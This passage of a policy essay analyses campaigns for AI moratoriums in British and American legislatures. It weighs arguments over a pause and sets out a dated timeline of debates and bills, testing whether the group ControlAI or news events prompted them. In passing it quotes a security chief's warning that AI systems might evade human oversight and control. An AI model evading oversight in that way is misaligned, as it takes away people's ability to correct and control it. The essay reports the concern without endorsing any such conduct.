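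Casar argues that the United States should adopt safeguards first. He says this would show other governments that the country is serious about a deal, and would also slow China down because Chinese models benefit from American technology. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead in a pause than opponents fear. But Chinese companies could still catch up during a long pause. They would then have less to copy and more reason to do their own research.

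Supporters also point to treaties between enemies. Sanders cites the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and Hunt cites the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones said that every country signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, within two years, but universal ratification came only in 2009. The nuclear agreement is the closest parallel for rivalry between great powers, but it was easier to verify than an AI moratorium would be, because inspectors could count missiles.

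A ban might also forfeit great benefits. Lord Patel, who thinks moratoriums don't work, told the Lords that AI could help scientists understand disease, find new sources of energy and manage climate change, and gave protein folding as an example. But AlphaFold, the system that solved that problem, is specialised, as Lord Tarassenko explained in the same debate. Neither bill's definition of superintelligence seems to cover it. The objection is stronger against the American pause on advanced AI and the British limits on precursor skills, because nobody knows which discoveries would need a more capable general system.

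British ministers would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. Clement-Jones replied that nobody could regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator. His argument is convincing if superintelligence is possible and near. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party doubted that current methods would even reach human-level intelligence. If she is right, a narrow ban would do almost no harm, since it would forbid something nobody can build, but limits on precursor skills would still restrict useful work.

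### What came before the summer of 2026

The order of events rules out some explanations for what legislators did.

| Date | Act | Evidence that a campaign was involved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Commons debate | The MP who opened it thanked two people from PauseAI |
| 8 January 2026 | Lords debate on controlling AI | Fairfax said ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech |
| 29 January 2026 | Lords debate on a moratorium | Hunt and Foster thanked ControlAI for its support |
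| By March 2026 | Canadian hearings | ControlAI says its work led to them and that its staff testified |
| By March 2026 | NC12 | ControlAI says it worked with Sobel to propose it |
| By 30 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | None found |
| 8 September 2026 | Sobel's bill | ControlAI drafted it |
| September 2026 | Letter from more than 70 MPs and peers | They asked the prime minister to back ControlAI's bill |
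| 23 September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | None found for the drafting |

The debates, the hearings and NC12 all came before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so neither that nor the events of September can have caused them. But earlier news may have helped prompt them. Fairfax based his question on a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that AI systems might "evade human oversight and control". Hunt quoted a warning Dario Amodei of Anthropic had issued the same week, and cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

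Five of the twelve peers in the first debate cited Anthropic's executives or its findings. ControlAI relies on such warnings from AI laboratories in its briefings, so it is hard to tell how much of a peer's concern came from Amodei and how much from whoever relayed his warnings to her.

ControlAI says that its coalition "led to" the two Lords debates. The record supports only the narrower claim that it helped several speakers prepare. Fairfax told the Lords that he had a lifelong interest in the subject, had first spoken about it there in his twenties and had returned to it two years earlier, so he might well have asked for a debate without the coalition. Foster took the second debate within a month as a sign of growing concern. But ControlAI had helped with both debates, so they were also a sign of an organised campaign, and not two independent signs of concern.

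The evidence that ControlAI caused the Canadian hearings is the group's own statement. If the committee invited ControlAI's staff to testify, that would show that legislators thought them worth hearing, but a committee can invite a campaign group to an inquiry it had already decided to hold.

Sobel's bill followed the break-in, but ControlAI's draft appears to date from May 2026 or earlier, so the break-in can't explain the bill's contents. It may have affected when Sobel introduced the bill and how his colleagues received it. Britain also had a new prime minister, who had appointed an AI minister to attend cabinet. Sobel mentioned that change in an article on superintelligence, so he may have thought the new government would be easier to persuade. The laboratory heads' calls for "pacing" came days after ControlAI announced the bill, too late to have prompted it.

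The letter from more than 70 parliamentarians is the action most closely tied to an outside event, Coxon's warning. Miotti himself wrote that the warning caused lawmakers "to wake up" to the threat. If so, ControlAI's briefings had not fully alarmed many of them. But they could ask for a specific bill within three days because ControlAI had already written one.

In the United States, Sanders introduced his data-centre moratorium in March, so he too wanted to slow AI down before the break-in. He and Casar proposed the ban in the last weeks before the midterms. The Associated Press saw it as a guide to how progressive Democrats would approach AI in those elections and in 2028, and noted that possible presidential candidates had rushed out their own proposals. The approaching election could explain why so many Democrats published plans in September, but not why Sanders and Casar chose a ban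 when others chose regulation.

Miotti mentions the Sanders–Casar bill as a sign of momentum but doesn't claim that ControlAI wrote it. That bill and the British one both target AI systems that improve AI, but campaigners and researchers had discussed that danger for years, so the similarity is weak evidence of a common author. The Future of Life Institute gave Sanders and Casar a platform at an event a week before they unveiled their bill. They had already announced it by then, and Casar had called for a ban the day before the event.

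ControlAI's expansion could help separate the effect of its briefings from that of the news. In March 2026 it was working in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and planned to enter France, Italy and Japan, the rest of the G7. Legislators in those three countries could read about the same break-in and resignation. If, before ControlAI arrived, they proposed bans about as often as legislators in the first four countries, the news would be the better explanation. If they began only after it arrived, the briefings would more likely be the cause, unless ControlAI had gone first to the countries where legislators were already interested.
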